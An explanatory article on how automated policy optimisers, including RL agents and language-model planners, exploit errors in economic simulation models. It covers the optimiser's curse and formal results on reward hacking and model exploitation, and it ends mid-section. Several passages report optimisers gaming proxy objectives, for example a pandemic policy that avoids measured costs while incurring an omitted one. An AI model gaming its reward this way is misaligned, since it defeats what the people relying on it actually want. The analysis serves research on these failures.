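# How automated policy optimisers exploit flaws in economic simulation models

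## Economic simulations, policy optimisers and how the combination fails

An economic simulation model is a computer model that takes an economic policy, such as an income-tax rate or a rule for setting interest rates, and predicts outcomes such as employment, inflation or tax revenue. Governments, central banks and researchers use these models to compare policies before they take effect. An analyst can compare a few policies by hand, running the model on each and reading the results. A policy optimiser automates this comparison and may try thousands of policies as it searches for the one with the highest score.

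Every simulation model simplifies the economy, so some of its predictions are wrong. An optimiser searching for the highest score tends to find policies whose scores are inflated by these errors. The chosen policy may then score highest because of a mistake in the model, or a gap in the formula that computes the score, and do badly in the real economy.

### Kinds of simulation model

The earliest models were macroeconometric. In the 1950s, economists used historical statistics to estimate equations for how totals such as consumption and investment move together, then ran the equations forward. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that such equations shift when policy does, because people revise their plans. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes how this argument, known as the Lucas critique, pushed economists towards dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models.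 These derive the path of the economy from households and firms that each optimise over time while random shocks hit them.

A tax microsimulation has a narrower scope. It applies the tax and benefit rules to records for a sample of households and adds up the resulting taxes and benefits. The simplest versions assume that nobody changes their behaviour when the rules change. Agent-based models instead simulate the behaviour of many individual households or firms, each following its own rules, and the economy's totals emerge from their actions. Some recent ones generate this behaviour by describing a household's circumstances to a language model in words and asking what that household would do.

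All of these need calibration, which means setting the model's parameters so that its output matches observed data.

### Kinds of policy optimiser

The search procedures differ mainly in what they need to know about the model.

- Grid search tries every setting on a fixed list, for instance each tax rate from 0 to 100% in steps of one point, and keeps the best.
- Optimal control works from the model's equations and solves for the path of interest rates or taxes that minimises a stated loss.
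- Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a decision-maker by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. It only has to run the model, so it copes with models too large to solve.
- Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate policies, drops the low scorers and makes new candidates by altering and recombining the high scorers.
- A language model can propose policies, read the simulated results and choose among them.

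An optimiser that acts as the government or central bank inside a simulation is called a planner. Mi and colleagues built one from a language model. It proposes tax or pension policies, a simulation of the US economy predicts the effects of each, and the language model chooses among them. When the goal was to raise GDP, the tax policies chosen this way produced a simulated GDP for 2025 that was 8.89% higher than under the policies the same language model chose unaided. Because the same simulation was used to choose the policies and to evaluate them, the figure measures how well the search worked but doesn't show how the policies would perform in the United States.

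In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts how economists and RL researchers model a problem. An economist's model specifies preferences, beliefs, constraints and a notion of equilibrium, while an RL researcher's consists of a probability law for the next state and a reward function. Economists spend most of their effort on getting the model right from data. RL researchers have traditionally enjoyed what Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence": they own the process that generates the data, can easily run it millions of times, and worry chiefly about computing time. This approach suits chess, where the simulator and the game are the same thing, but it works badly when the simulator stands in for a national economy. Rawat lists the need for accurate simulators among the limits on what RL has achieved.

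### True objective, proxy objective and three sources of error

The true objective, J(π), measures how well a policy π achieves what the people commissioning it want in the real economy once it is in force. Nobody can compute J in advance, so the optimiser uses a proxy objective, Ĵ(π), a formula that it evaluates on simulated outcomes. It returns π̂, the policy with the highest Ĵ, but the commissioners would have preferred π*, the policy with the highest J. By adopting π̂ instead of π*, they lose J(π*) − J(π̂). The result also differs from what the proxy led them to expect, with a shortfall of Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂).

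Ĵ can diverge from J because the formula omits something. When Mi and colleagues set their planner to raise a measure of social welfare through taxes, it raised final-year welfare in the simulation by 34.40% and lowered GDP by 11.11%. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the government also cared about GDP, which the formula left out. A formula can also omit effects that arrive later. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, designed a system that trains a language model by RL inside six DSGE simulators, and first tried hand-picked actions under a short-horizon score. In a simulated recession, a small policy cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. The harms of acting appear immediately and the benefits may take several quarters, so a short-horizon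 score can train an optimiser to do nothing. Dubey and colleagues showed only that this score could not measure whether the cuts help later, not that they do.

The predicted responses may be wrong even if the formula is right. Mi and colleagues ran the same burst of early government borrowing through their own simulation and through an older life-cycle model by the economist Mark Gertler. Relative to each model's reference path, output rose by 0.098% in their simulation and fell by 0.489% in Gertler's. An optimiser told to maximise output would favour the borrowing in the first model and reject it in the second. At most one model can be right about the direction, and because the borrowing never happened, there is no real outcome to check them against.

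Bugs and numerical errors are a separate problem, in which the program fails to compute what its designers specified. For example, a tax may be entered in the wrong units, or a solver may stop before it converges. Dubey and colleagues warn that a simulation can run without reporting an error and "still implement the wrong transition", moving the economy to the wrong next state. They call for checks before training starts: a replay must reproduce the same history, two copies of the economy in which nobody acts must stay equal, and each shock must have an effect in the right direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists simulator bugs separately from flawed rewards among common faults, and gives impossible behaviour as the symptom.

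These sources overlap. If a simulated household can borrow without limit and never repay, for example, a programmer would call that a bug and an economist would call it a missing constraint. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. They separate systems that gamed the training signal from systems that broke the intended constraints of their environment, but describe their categories as somewhat overlapping.

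Reward hacking means raising the proxy objective while the true objective falls. Model exploitation means favouring a policy because the simulation predicts its outcomes wrongly, when it would rank lower in the real economy. Many writers use "reward hacking" for both, but the two problems need different repairs. Reward hacking calls for adding the goal that the score leaves out, and model exploitation calls for correcting the simulation's predictions, for example by using better data on how people respond to taxes.

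### A worked example

Suppose a government wants only to raise as much revenue as possible from one tax, so that the formula is correct and only the predicted response can be wrong. The tax rate t has never gone above 40%. Analysts fit a line to the past data and find that the tax base, the amount of income on which people pay the tax, is 100(1 − 0.5t). Revenue is the rate times the base, or 100t − 50t². This rises until t = 100%, where it equals 50, so the optimiser returns a tax rate of 100%.

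The real base follows the same line up to a tax rate of 40%. Above that, avoidance becomes worth the trouble, so people hire accountants, move income abroad or take it in untaxed forms, and the base shrinks by a further 125(t − 0.4)².

| Tax rate | Simulated base | Real base | Simulated revenue | Real revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 90 | 18 | 18 |
| 40% | 80 | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| 60% | 70 | 65 | 42 | 39 |
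| 80% | 60 | 40 | 48 | 32 |
| 100% | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

Real revenue peaks at about 39, at a rate near 61%. The government collects 5, which is 45 less than the 50 it expected and 34 less than the peak. Leaving the rate at 40% would have raised 32, more than any rate above 80% raises.

The simulation fitted the past perfectly, but this did not prevent the failure. The simulated and real tax bases are identical at rates from 0 to 40%, so the error is zero at every data point. The standard precaution of testing the model on held-back data would not reveal the flaw, because those years also had rates of 40% or less. A longer record covering the same range of rates would not help either. Even the slopes match at 40%, because the avoidance term starts out flat. If a careful finance ministry tried 45% first, the base would be about 77.2 instead of the predicted 77.5, and most people would attribute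 the difference to noise.

So the data supported the model only at rates that had already been tried, and the optimiser chose others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same fault in systems that learn from a fixed set of records. They pick actions that the records do not cover and whose predicted value is high "only because the critic extrapolates badly". The critic is the component that estimates value.

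Something similar may be happening in less artificial models. In the simulation by Mi and colleagues, the simulated and observed distributions of household consumption overlap by 94.9%. Predictions of how an individual household changes its behaviour are much weaker. Their error is 0.88 for consumption and 0.94 for hours worked, where 1 is the error from guessing the average change for every household. Yet the choice of policy depends on how households respond. The GDP gain from the planner's tax policies comes through hours worked, which rise by 13.29% in the simulation after income taxes fall. Individual households are noisy, so the average response to a tax cut could still be about right, but the 94.9% overlap doesn't test this because it compares levels of consumption rather than changes in behaviour.

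### Exploitation and ordinary forecast error

All economic forecasts have errors, and most of these errors have nothing to do with exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy performs strictly better than another in the model but strictly worse in the real system, regardless of the size of the forecast error.

If the real tax base in the example were four-fifths of the simulated one at every rate, with no extra avoidance, a 100% rate would raise 40 instead of the forecast 50. The forecast would be badly wrong, but the optimiser's advice would be correct because 100% would still be the best rate. The optimiser exploits the simulation in the original example, where a 100% rate raises more than a 40% rate in the simulation, by 50 to 32, but less in reality, by 5 to 32.

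The flawed model in the original example also gets some rankings right. It overstates revenue at 60%, but it correctly ranks 60% above 40%. If the government forbids the optimiser to go above 60%, the search returns 60%, which yields revenue within a twentieth of a point of the best possible. The damage a flaw does therefore depends on the range the optimiser can search, and an analyst who compares two or three moderate proposals may use a faulty model for years without harm.

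### Goodhart's law

Something similar to the tax example happened in British monetary policy. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England were estimating demand-for-money equations, which predict how much money people and firms want to hold given incomes, prices and interest rates. One of the economists concluded in 1972 that the equations explained the past well enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". But the Bank had already changed the system through a reform called Competition and Credit Control, which took effect in September 1971. The Bank dropped its ceilings on bank lending, the banks gave up the cartel that had fixed their interest rates, and the authorities planned to steer credit through market interest rates.

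Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, tested the equations against later data. The equation for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, was based on data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. It underpredicted M3 growth in nine of the next ten quarters, and eight of the misses were statistically significant. The equation for narrow money did better, with two significant misses in ten quarters. Needham (2014) puts the growth of the broad money supply at 72 per cent by December 1973, when the authorities in effect abandoned the policy.

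The old data could not have given much warning because, as with the 40% ceiling, they contained almost no variation in the variable that was about to change. Goodhart (2014), who was working at the Bank at the time, recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that the cartel had fixed the pattern of relative interest rates for decades, so nobody had any experience of what would happen when it moved. Hacche had tried the interest rate on deposits as an explanation in the pre-reform data and found no significant effect.

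Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, stated the general lesson at a conference in Sydney in 1975. In the wording given by Goodhart (2006), any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the original as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He had noticed that in most countries the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money the authorities had chosen as their target.

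The British evidence supports a weaker claim than the law's wording. Hacche blamed the 1971 reform, which made banks compete for large deposits and so made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold. That explanation works whether or not anybody was targeting M3. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, later estimated an equation for 1964 to 1985 that included the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts. The equation showed no sign of instability from the reform and forecast well for twenty quarters beyond its sample. His results suggest that a stable relationship existed all along and the Bank's equation lacked a variable. Economists can look for that variable, but an optimiser has only the equation it is given, so a missing variable affects it in the same way as a collapsed regularity.

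### Who is exploiting what

Goodhart's memoir of the reform also describes banks getting round a rule. The authorities hoped to restrain lending by making each bank hold a minimum ratio of liquid assets, meaning assets it could quickly turn into cash. Commercial bills, which are short-term business debt, counted as liquid. A bank short of liquid assets could adjust its interest rates so that customers borrowed through bills instead of ordinary advances. It then met the ratio while the lending continued. The taxpayers in the worked example do much the same when they take income in untaxed forms.

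People who game a rule are responding to the real rule in the real economy, and they can do so even when nobody's model contains an error. A simulation can include their behaviour, and a planner that searches such a simulation will allow for it. If the analysts had known about the avoidance term, the optimiser would have returned 61%. A planner can exploit a model only if the model contains an error, which could be as simple as a misplaced decimal point in the code and need not involve tax avoidance. RL experiments with simulated workers can contain both problems at once, with workers who dodge the planner's taxes and a planner that exploits flaws in the simulation.

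Goodhart notes in his first-person account that officials who have set a target want to show that they met it, and may look away when they see the people they regulate manipulating the outcome. The official statistics then improve, and nobody involved has a reason to question the improvement.

The tax example combines the two kinds of exploitation, because the simulation leaves out avoidance by taxpayers. The government can fix this in two ways. It can add avoidance to the model, which lowers the recommended rate to 61% and the expected revenue to 39. Or it can change the economy itself by closing the loopholes. If it closed them completely, the avoidance term would be zero, the original simulation would be correct, and a 100% tax would really raise 50.

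## What theory proves about optimising in an imperfect model

The tax example contains one large error, exactly where the search was bound to end up. Most simulation models instead contain many smaller errors, some of which make policies look better than they are and others worse. These errors may well cancel out across all policies, but a proof that uses no economics shows that they don't cancel out for the policy with the highest score.

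### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an analyst scores n policies. Policy i has a true value μ(i) and an estimated value V(i). The estimates are unbiased, which means that if the analyst repeated the exercise many times, the average of V(i) would equal μ(i). The government adopts the policy with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, on average, the true value of the adopted policy falls short of its estimate.

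The proof rests on a general fact about uncertain numbers, that the expected maximum is at least the maximum expectation:

E[max V(i)] ≥ max E[V(i)]

To see why, let b be the policy that is truly best. In every repetition, the adopted policy's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for b, so on average it is at least μ(b). The adopted policy's true value can never exceed μ(b). Its average estimate is therefore at least as high as its average true value, and strictly higher whenever the errors are sometimes large enough to make the wrong policy win.

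The gap depends on how many policies the optimiser compares. The table assumes that the policies are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Policies compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler calculated the figures up to ten, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces them. The last two come from Ben-Haim's formula for the expected maximum of n estimates, the integral of v·n·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹·f(v), where f is the probability density of a single estimate and F its cumulative distribution. If a simulation's GDP estimates have a standard error of half a per cent, a search over 1,000 equally good policies will show, on average, a gain of about 1.6% that doesn't exist.

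In that case, the chosen policy is no worse than the best available one, because all the policies were equally good, but its result still falls far short of the prediction. The curse is a theorem about this shortfall, which will strain the budget of a government that overspends because it believed the 1.6%.

The curse weakens when policies differ in true value, but it persists over larger differences than one might expect. Smith and Winkler took three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart. The analyst picked the best one 73% of the time and still overestimated the winner by 0.54 standard deviations on average. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the analyst was right 98% of the time and the overestimate fell to 0.07. Smith and Winkler originally reported these overestimates as 0.22 and 0.00 because of an error in their simulation model. They published a correction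 (Smith and Winkler, 2007) after a consultant, Tim Nieman, alerted them to the mistake.

The overestimate also depends a good deal on whether the errors are independent. In another of their examples, which Ben-Haim also reproduces, two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by half the fixed amount on average. If the two errors always go the same way, the overestimate averages zero.

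Many errors in economic simulations are shared across policies. If a model overstates growth by the same amount under every policy, the ranking of policies does not change. A 40% tax rate and a 41% tax rate share nearly all their errors, so a grid of 1,000 tax rates contains far fewer than 1,000 independent errors. The table's figure for 1,000 is therefore too high for a fine search over one instrument. A search that varies taxes, benefits and interest rates together comes closer to that figure. Errors with fatter tails than the normal distribution would raise the figure, for example if the model were wildly off for a few policies.

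Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior belief about how good such policies usually are. Suppose the true values of policies of this type are normally distributed around m with standard deviation τ, and the estimate has error σ. The corrected value is

m + (V − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

which pulls every estimate towards m, and pulls harder when the error is large. If the prior is right, this removes the curse entirely. The corrected value is the expected true value given all the estimates, and the choice depends on nothing but those estimates, so choosing adds no further bias.

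If all the errors are the same size, the correction lowers high scores without changing which policy comes first, as a reader pointed out under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online summary of the paper. If the errors differ, the correction can change the winner. For example, with m = 0 and τ = 1, a radical policy that scores 3 with an error of 1 is corrected to 1.5, and a modest policy that scores 2 with an error of 0.5 is corrected to 1.6, so the modest policy wins. This is a respectable argument for discounting a policy's simulated results more heavily the further it lies from anything governments have tried.

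The remedy requires values for τ and σ, which are hard to obtain. Ben-Haim raises the same problem about the probability distributions it relies on. In economic models, σ is hardest to estimate where it matters, at settings no government has tried, such as the tax rates above 40% in the worked example.

### Simulation optimisation bias

The curse applies to someone with a list of noisy estimates. A policy optimiser is in a slightly different position because its simulation model may run without noise, while the parameters supplied by calibration are uncertain. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) analyses this version of the problem for robots that learn in a physics simulator with uncertain masses and friction coefficients.

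Let θ be the settings of the policy and ξ the uncertain parameters, and let J(θ, ξ) be the result of the policy when the parameters are ξ. The optimiser draws n sets of parameters, scores each θ by its average result over them, written Ĵₙ(θ), and picks the best. The simulation optimisation bias is

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)]

or the average score of the simulated winner minus the best result that any policy could really achieve on average. It can never be negative, for the same reason as before.

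A hypothetical example shows how unbiased errors still produce it. A government is considering moving an amount θ of spending from cities to the countryside, where a negative θ means moving money the other way. Each unit moved changes output by ξ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the disruption reduces the payoff by θ²/2. The total payoff is therefore θξ − θ²/2. Since ξ averages zero, the best policy is to move nothing, which gives a payoff of 0.

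Suppose a planner draws one value of ξ and optimises θ for that draw. The best θ is 1 if the draw is +1 and −1 if it is −1. The simulated payoff is ½ in both cases, but the true average payoff of either policy is −½. The draws of ξ are unbiased, and so is the simulated payoff of every fixed θ. The simulated payoff of the chosen policy is too high because the planner picks θ after the draw and always gives it the same sign as ξ.

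The government expected ½ and gets −½, a shortfall of 1. Half of that is the bias, ½ − 0, and the other half is a real loss, 0 − (−½), from moving money that should have stayed put. Muratore and colleagues call the second part the optimality gap. The shortfall is always the sum of the two, so a government can't tell from the shortfall alone whether it chose badly or merely expected too much.

More draws reduce the bias. In the spending example, the bias is 1/(2n) with n draws, so going from one draw to ten cuts it from 0.5 to 0.05. Muratore and colleagues show that, in general, the expected score of the simulated winner never rises as n increases. This is because an average over n + 1 draws is also the average of the n + 1 smaller averages that each leave out one draw, and a single policy used for all of them can't score higher on average than separate policies tailored to each. Muratore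 and colleagues also use an estimate of the gap to decide when to stop training.

All this assumes that the real system is one more draw from the same distribution. If every draw omits tax avoidance, averaging over a million of them does not correct the omission. Robotics has a close parallel. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, note that simulators often understate friction, so the resulting motor commands can be too weak to get the robot moving. They add that a simulator remains an approximation even when engineers have measured its parameters very accurately.

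### When the score is wrong

The results above concern how much an optimiser overestimates the value of the policy it chooses. A second group of theorems uses no probability distribution over errors. These theorems concern only whether the proxy and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

These theorems use the standard formal setting of RL, the Markov decision process. The economy is in one of finitely many states. Each period the planner takes an action, and the state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value J is the expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ each period.

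Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A reward function is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same under it, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The main theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open subset, which is a region where the planner can change every action probability slightly in any direction. Any two non-trivial reward functions are then either equivalent or hackable. So a non-trivial proxy that approximates or simplifies the true objective, but isn't equivalent to it, always ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order.

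Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Its designers reward only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is harmless as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no set of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. If the robot can randomise, the two rewards can rank its behaviour in opposite orders. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 40% of days, scores an average of 0.4 under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward.

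The theorem holds because value is linear in visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function is therefore like a uniform slope across the space of visit counts. If two slopes point in different directions, some step goes uphill on one and downhill on the other. Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even among policies that are near-optimal under the proxy, or among those that hardly randomise, because both sets still contain open regions.

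The results are more favourable when the list of policies is finite. For almost any such list and any true reward function, there is a non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward function but doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies. One can be found by gradually turning the true reward function into its own negative. At some point a first pair of policies ties, just before swapping places, and the reward function at that point no longer distinguishes those two but reverses no pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later corrected the result, pointing out that it fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. The result guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that the one a ministry has written down is safe.

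### When the model is wrong

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward function fixed and varies the transition model, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. In symbols, the earlier definition of exploitability is that the simulation's transition model T and the economy's T′ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

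J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The proof for reward functions doesn't carry over to transition models, even though the definitions have much the same form. A policy has the same visit counts under two reward functions but different ones under two transition models, because the economy moves differently, so there is no common space in which both values are linear. The paper's Theorem 1 uses gradients instead. The value of a policy changes smoothly with its action probabilities, so at any policy each model has a gradient, the direction of change that raises value fastest. If the two gradients point the same way everywhere in an open region, the paper proves that the two models rank all policies alike. If they point in different directions anywhere, some change of policy raises value in one model and lowers it in the other, and a small step each way along that change gives two policies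 that the models rank in opposite orders. So any two transition models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable on every policy set with an open subset. Theorem 1 covers reversals between two value functions whether they differ in their transition models or in their reward functions, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case.

A simulation can get the direction of every tax's effect right and still show a gain from a change that loses revenue. Suppose an extra point of income tax raises simulated revenue by 3 and an extra point of sales tax raises it by 1, while in reality each raises revenue by 2. Raising income tax by one point and cutting sales tax by two then increases simulated revenue by 1 but reduces real revenue by 2. With a single tax, a model misranks two neighbouring rates only if it gets the direction of the effect wrong, but with two taxes it is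 enough to get the ratio of the effects wrong, and every further policy instrument adds ratios that can be wrong.

Under the theorem, an inaccurate model counts as equivalent to the true one if its errors don't change the ranking of policies, as when a simulation overstates the tax base by the same proportion at every tax rate.

For finite lists of policies, the guarantee that Skalse and colleagues found for rewards has no counterpart for models. The argument for rewards relied on negating a reward function, which can't be done with transition probabilities. The paper gives an example with two states, two actions and three policies, in which the planner earns 1 whenever its action matches the state. One policy always matches, one never does, and one matches in a single state. Under every possible transition model, the first earns the most, the second nothing, and the third an amount in between.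 No wrong model ranks the three differently, so none can be both different and safe.

This breaks the general guarantee, but the example is not dangerous, since no planner could exploit any model of it. The finding is better read as a gap in what anyone can certify. A ministry that compares five proposals may be safe, as section one's comparison of 40% and 60% tax rates was, but no known general condition can confirm that it is safe just because the list is short. The paper leaves open whether a simple condition exists.

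Whenever a wrong model misranks two policies π and π′, some change to the reward function reverses their order within that model. The changed function rewards the planner for whatever π′ does more often than π. Analysts who know about a misranking can therefore correct it through the score, for instance with a penalty on tax rates above 61%, without changing the model. This corrects one pair and may leave others misranked. Changes to the transition model cannot always replace changes to the reward. In the three-policy example, reversing the sign of the reward reverses the whole ranking, which no change to the transition model can do.

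### The safe horizon

Two misranked policies may differ by a trivial amount. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance ε and counts a misranked pair only if the gap between the two policies exceeds ε in each model. This makes it possible to say when a model is safe.

Model error, δ, is the total variation distance between the two transition models: the largest amount of probability that one of them puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of periods that count. For rewards between 0 and 1 per period, no pair breaches the tolerance on any policy set as long as the effective horizon is at most

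H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1, the most a planner can earn in one period, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon with tolerance 1, in periods |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

A model that misplaces 1% of the probability is safe for 11 periods, which is under three years if a period is a quarter. Macroeconomists often discount by 0.99 a quarter, which gives an effective horizon of 100 quarters. To be safe over that horizon, a model can misplace only about 0.01% of the probability.

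The formula comes from a result by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Writing h for the effective horizon, they prove that the value of any policy differs between the two models by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

If one model favours π by more than ε and the other favours π′ by more than ε, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. That can't happen if each error is at most ε, so the safe horizon is the point at which B reaches ε. With δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1 at h = 11. At h = 100 it is about 50, half the planner's maximum earnings of 100. The older version of the lemma gives 99 for the same case, so it rules out almost nothing.

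Lobel and Parr also bound the government's loss. If the simulation's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most B, the policy that is best in the simulation is worth at most 2B less than the policy that is truly best. In the worst case, the estimate is B too high for the first policy and B too low for the second. In the 11-period case, the government therefore loses at most 2 out of a possible 11. Unlike the theorems about pairs, this bound applies to the policy that the optimiser returns.

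The limit on error is so strict at long horizons partly because the tolerance is held at 1, which is 9% of the maximum total reward over 11 periods but only 1% over 100. A government that would accept a misranking worth 10% of the maximum could plan over 100 periods with an error of about 0.0011, about eleven times what a tolerance of 1 permits. When the tolerance is a fixed share of the maximum, the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

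### How far the theorems reach

A model is exploitable over a set of policies if it ranks even one pair of them in the wrong order, including a pair that no optimiser would ever return. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a pair even when the problem is a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value, which a search is unlikely to find. As an example, they say that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

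The theorems apply to the policies that score within any fixed margin of the simulated best, however small, so there is always a misranked pair near the top. But they don't guarantee that the difference between the two is large, or that the top-scoring policy is one of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of hacking that is closer to what a government would want to know. It starts from a base policy, such as the one now in force, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, a planner that misses the best tax rate but still improves on the current one has not hacked the proxy.

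A different weakness of the horizon bound is that it describes the worst case. Suppose that under one model policy A keeps the economy in a good state for ever, while policy B carries a 1% chance each quarter of a permanent slump, and that under the other model the policies' effects are reversed. At a horizon of 100 quarters, each model values its better policy at 100 and the other at about 50. The gap is this large because the slump never ends. If the economy had a 10% chance of recovering in each quarter of a slump, the gap would be about 8. Most recessions do end, so the bound is probably far too pessimistic for many policies, though less so for those with lasting effects, such as policies on public debt or pensions.

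But an error of 0.01 is a much stricter standard than it sounds. All these theorems assume finitely many states, while most macroeconomic models treat output and inflation as continuous, and total variation distance does not depend on how close a wrong prediction is to the right one. If the range of output growth is divided into very fine steps, and the quarterly shocks to it are normal with a standard deviation of one percentage point, then δ = 0.01 means that the model's average forecast is off by no more than about 0.025 points in every state and after every action, including actions no government has ever taken. No economic model comes near this, and no data set could confirm it if one did. A model without random shocks does even worse. If it predicts 2.1% growth and the truth is 2.0%, δ is 1 and the safe horizon with tolerance 1 is two periods. The formula is therefore more useful for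 showing how error and horizon trade off than for certifying any actual model.

Theorem 1 also does not match how governments write policy. A central bank's interest-rate rule may have three coefficients, one each for inflation, output and last quarter's rate. Such rules form a thin slice of all the policies the bank could follow, and the theorem does not apply to this slice because it contains no open subset. The reasoning about gradients still applies within it, though. If the model gets the relative effects of two coefficients wrong at some setting, as with the two taxes, it misranks a pair of rules near that setting. A simple rule does leave the optimiser fewer directions in which to go wrong.

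Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting the set of policies or the optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses the second option. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will do worse than the status quo unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, under mild conditions, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent beats the status quo, however little information the designers can convey. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, so someone designing a tax planner would still have to find both.

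## Experiments with objectives that leave something out

Theorems about misranked pairs don't establish whether the chosen policy does any harm, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes. Experiments can settle this case by case. Researchers write down a full objective, remove or distort part of it, and train a policy on the altered objective in a simulator. They then score that policy on the full objective in the same simulator, so errors in the simulator's predictions can't explain a bad result.

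### A pandemic simulator without politics

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed objectives in four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, the blood glucose of a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. The pandemic simulator comes closest to economic policy. It follows the spread of a virus through a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each simulated day, the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and then raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions, on a scale of five levels. Tighter restrictions slow the virus but hurt the economy. The objective uses the level of restrictions as a stand-in for economic harm and doesn't measure jobs or output.

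The proxy objective penalises infections and tight restrictions. The true objective also includes political cost, which is high when a government imposes restrictions while people see little sign of infection. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weights for a later version of the task: 10 on infections, 0.1 on the level of restrictions, 0.01 on abrupt changes and, in the true objective only, 10 on political cost. The terms have different units, so the two weights of 10 don't make infections and political cost equally important.

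Pan and colleagues represented each policy with a neural network and varied its number of adjustable parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the simulator. In the pandemic task, larger networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. The true score fell abruptly at a certain size, where the policy's behaviour also changed. The larger network tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, while intensive-care use was still low. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy did well on everything the proxy measured, but it incurred the political cost that the proxy left out.

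To act this early, a policy must pick up faint signs in the test results, which may be why only the more capable optimiser did it. Consistent with this, when Pan and colleagues raised the rate of random testing, which gave the policy better information, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true score fell slightly. They varied the length of training only in the Atari game, where the two scores rose together at first and then the true score fell as training went on.

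A reader could reasonably prefer the larger network's policy, which protects both hospitals and the economy. Its only fault is that the public might resent it, and it counts as reward hacking because the researchers included political cost in the true objective. The tax planner that maximised welfare but lowered GDP raised the same difficulty. In the glucose simulator, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health as the proxy and left out the cost of treatment. *Correlated Proxies* uses a version in which the proxy is saving money and the true objective is health. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives a pandemic task more than one true objective. Under one of them, a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the share of people who are critically ill is penalised as much as a one-level change in restrictions. A government would have to choose such a weighting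 itself, because experiments cannot determine which one is right.

### Wrong weights, missing terms and sudden shifts

In the pandemic task, Pan and colleagues also tried a proxy that included every term but gave health too little weight, and this flaw didn't lower the true score. They sorted all nine proxies by type.

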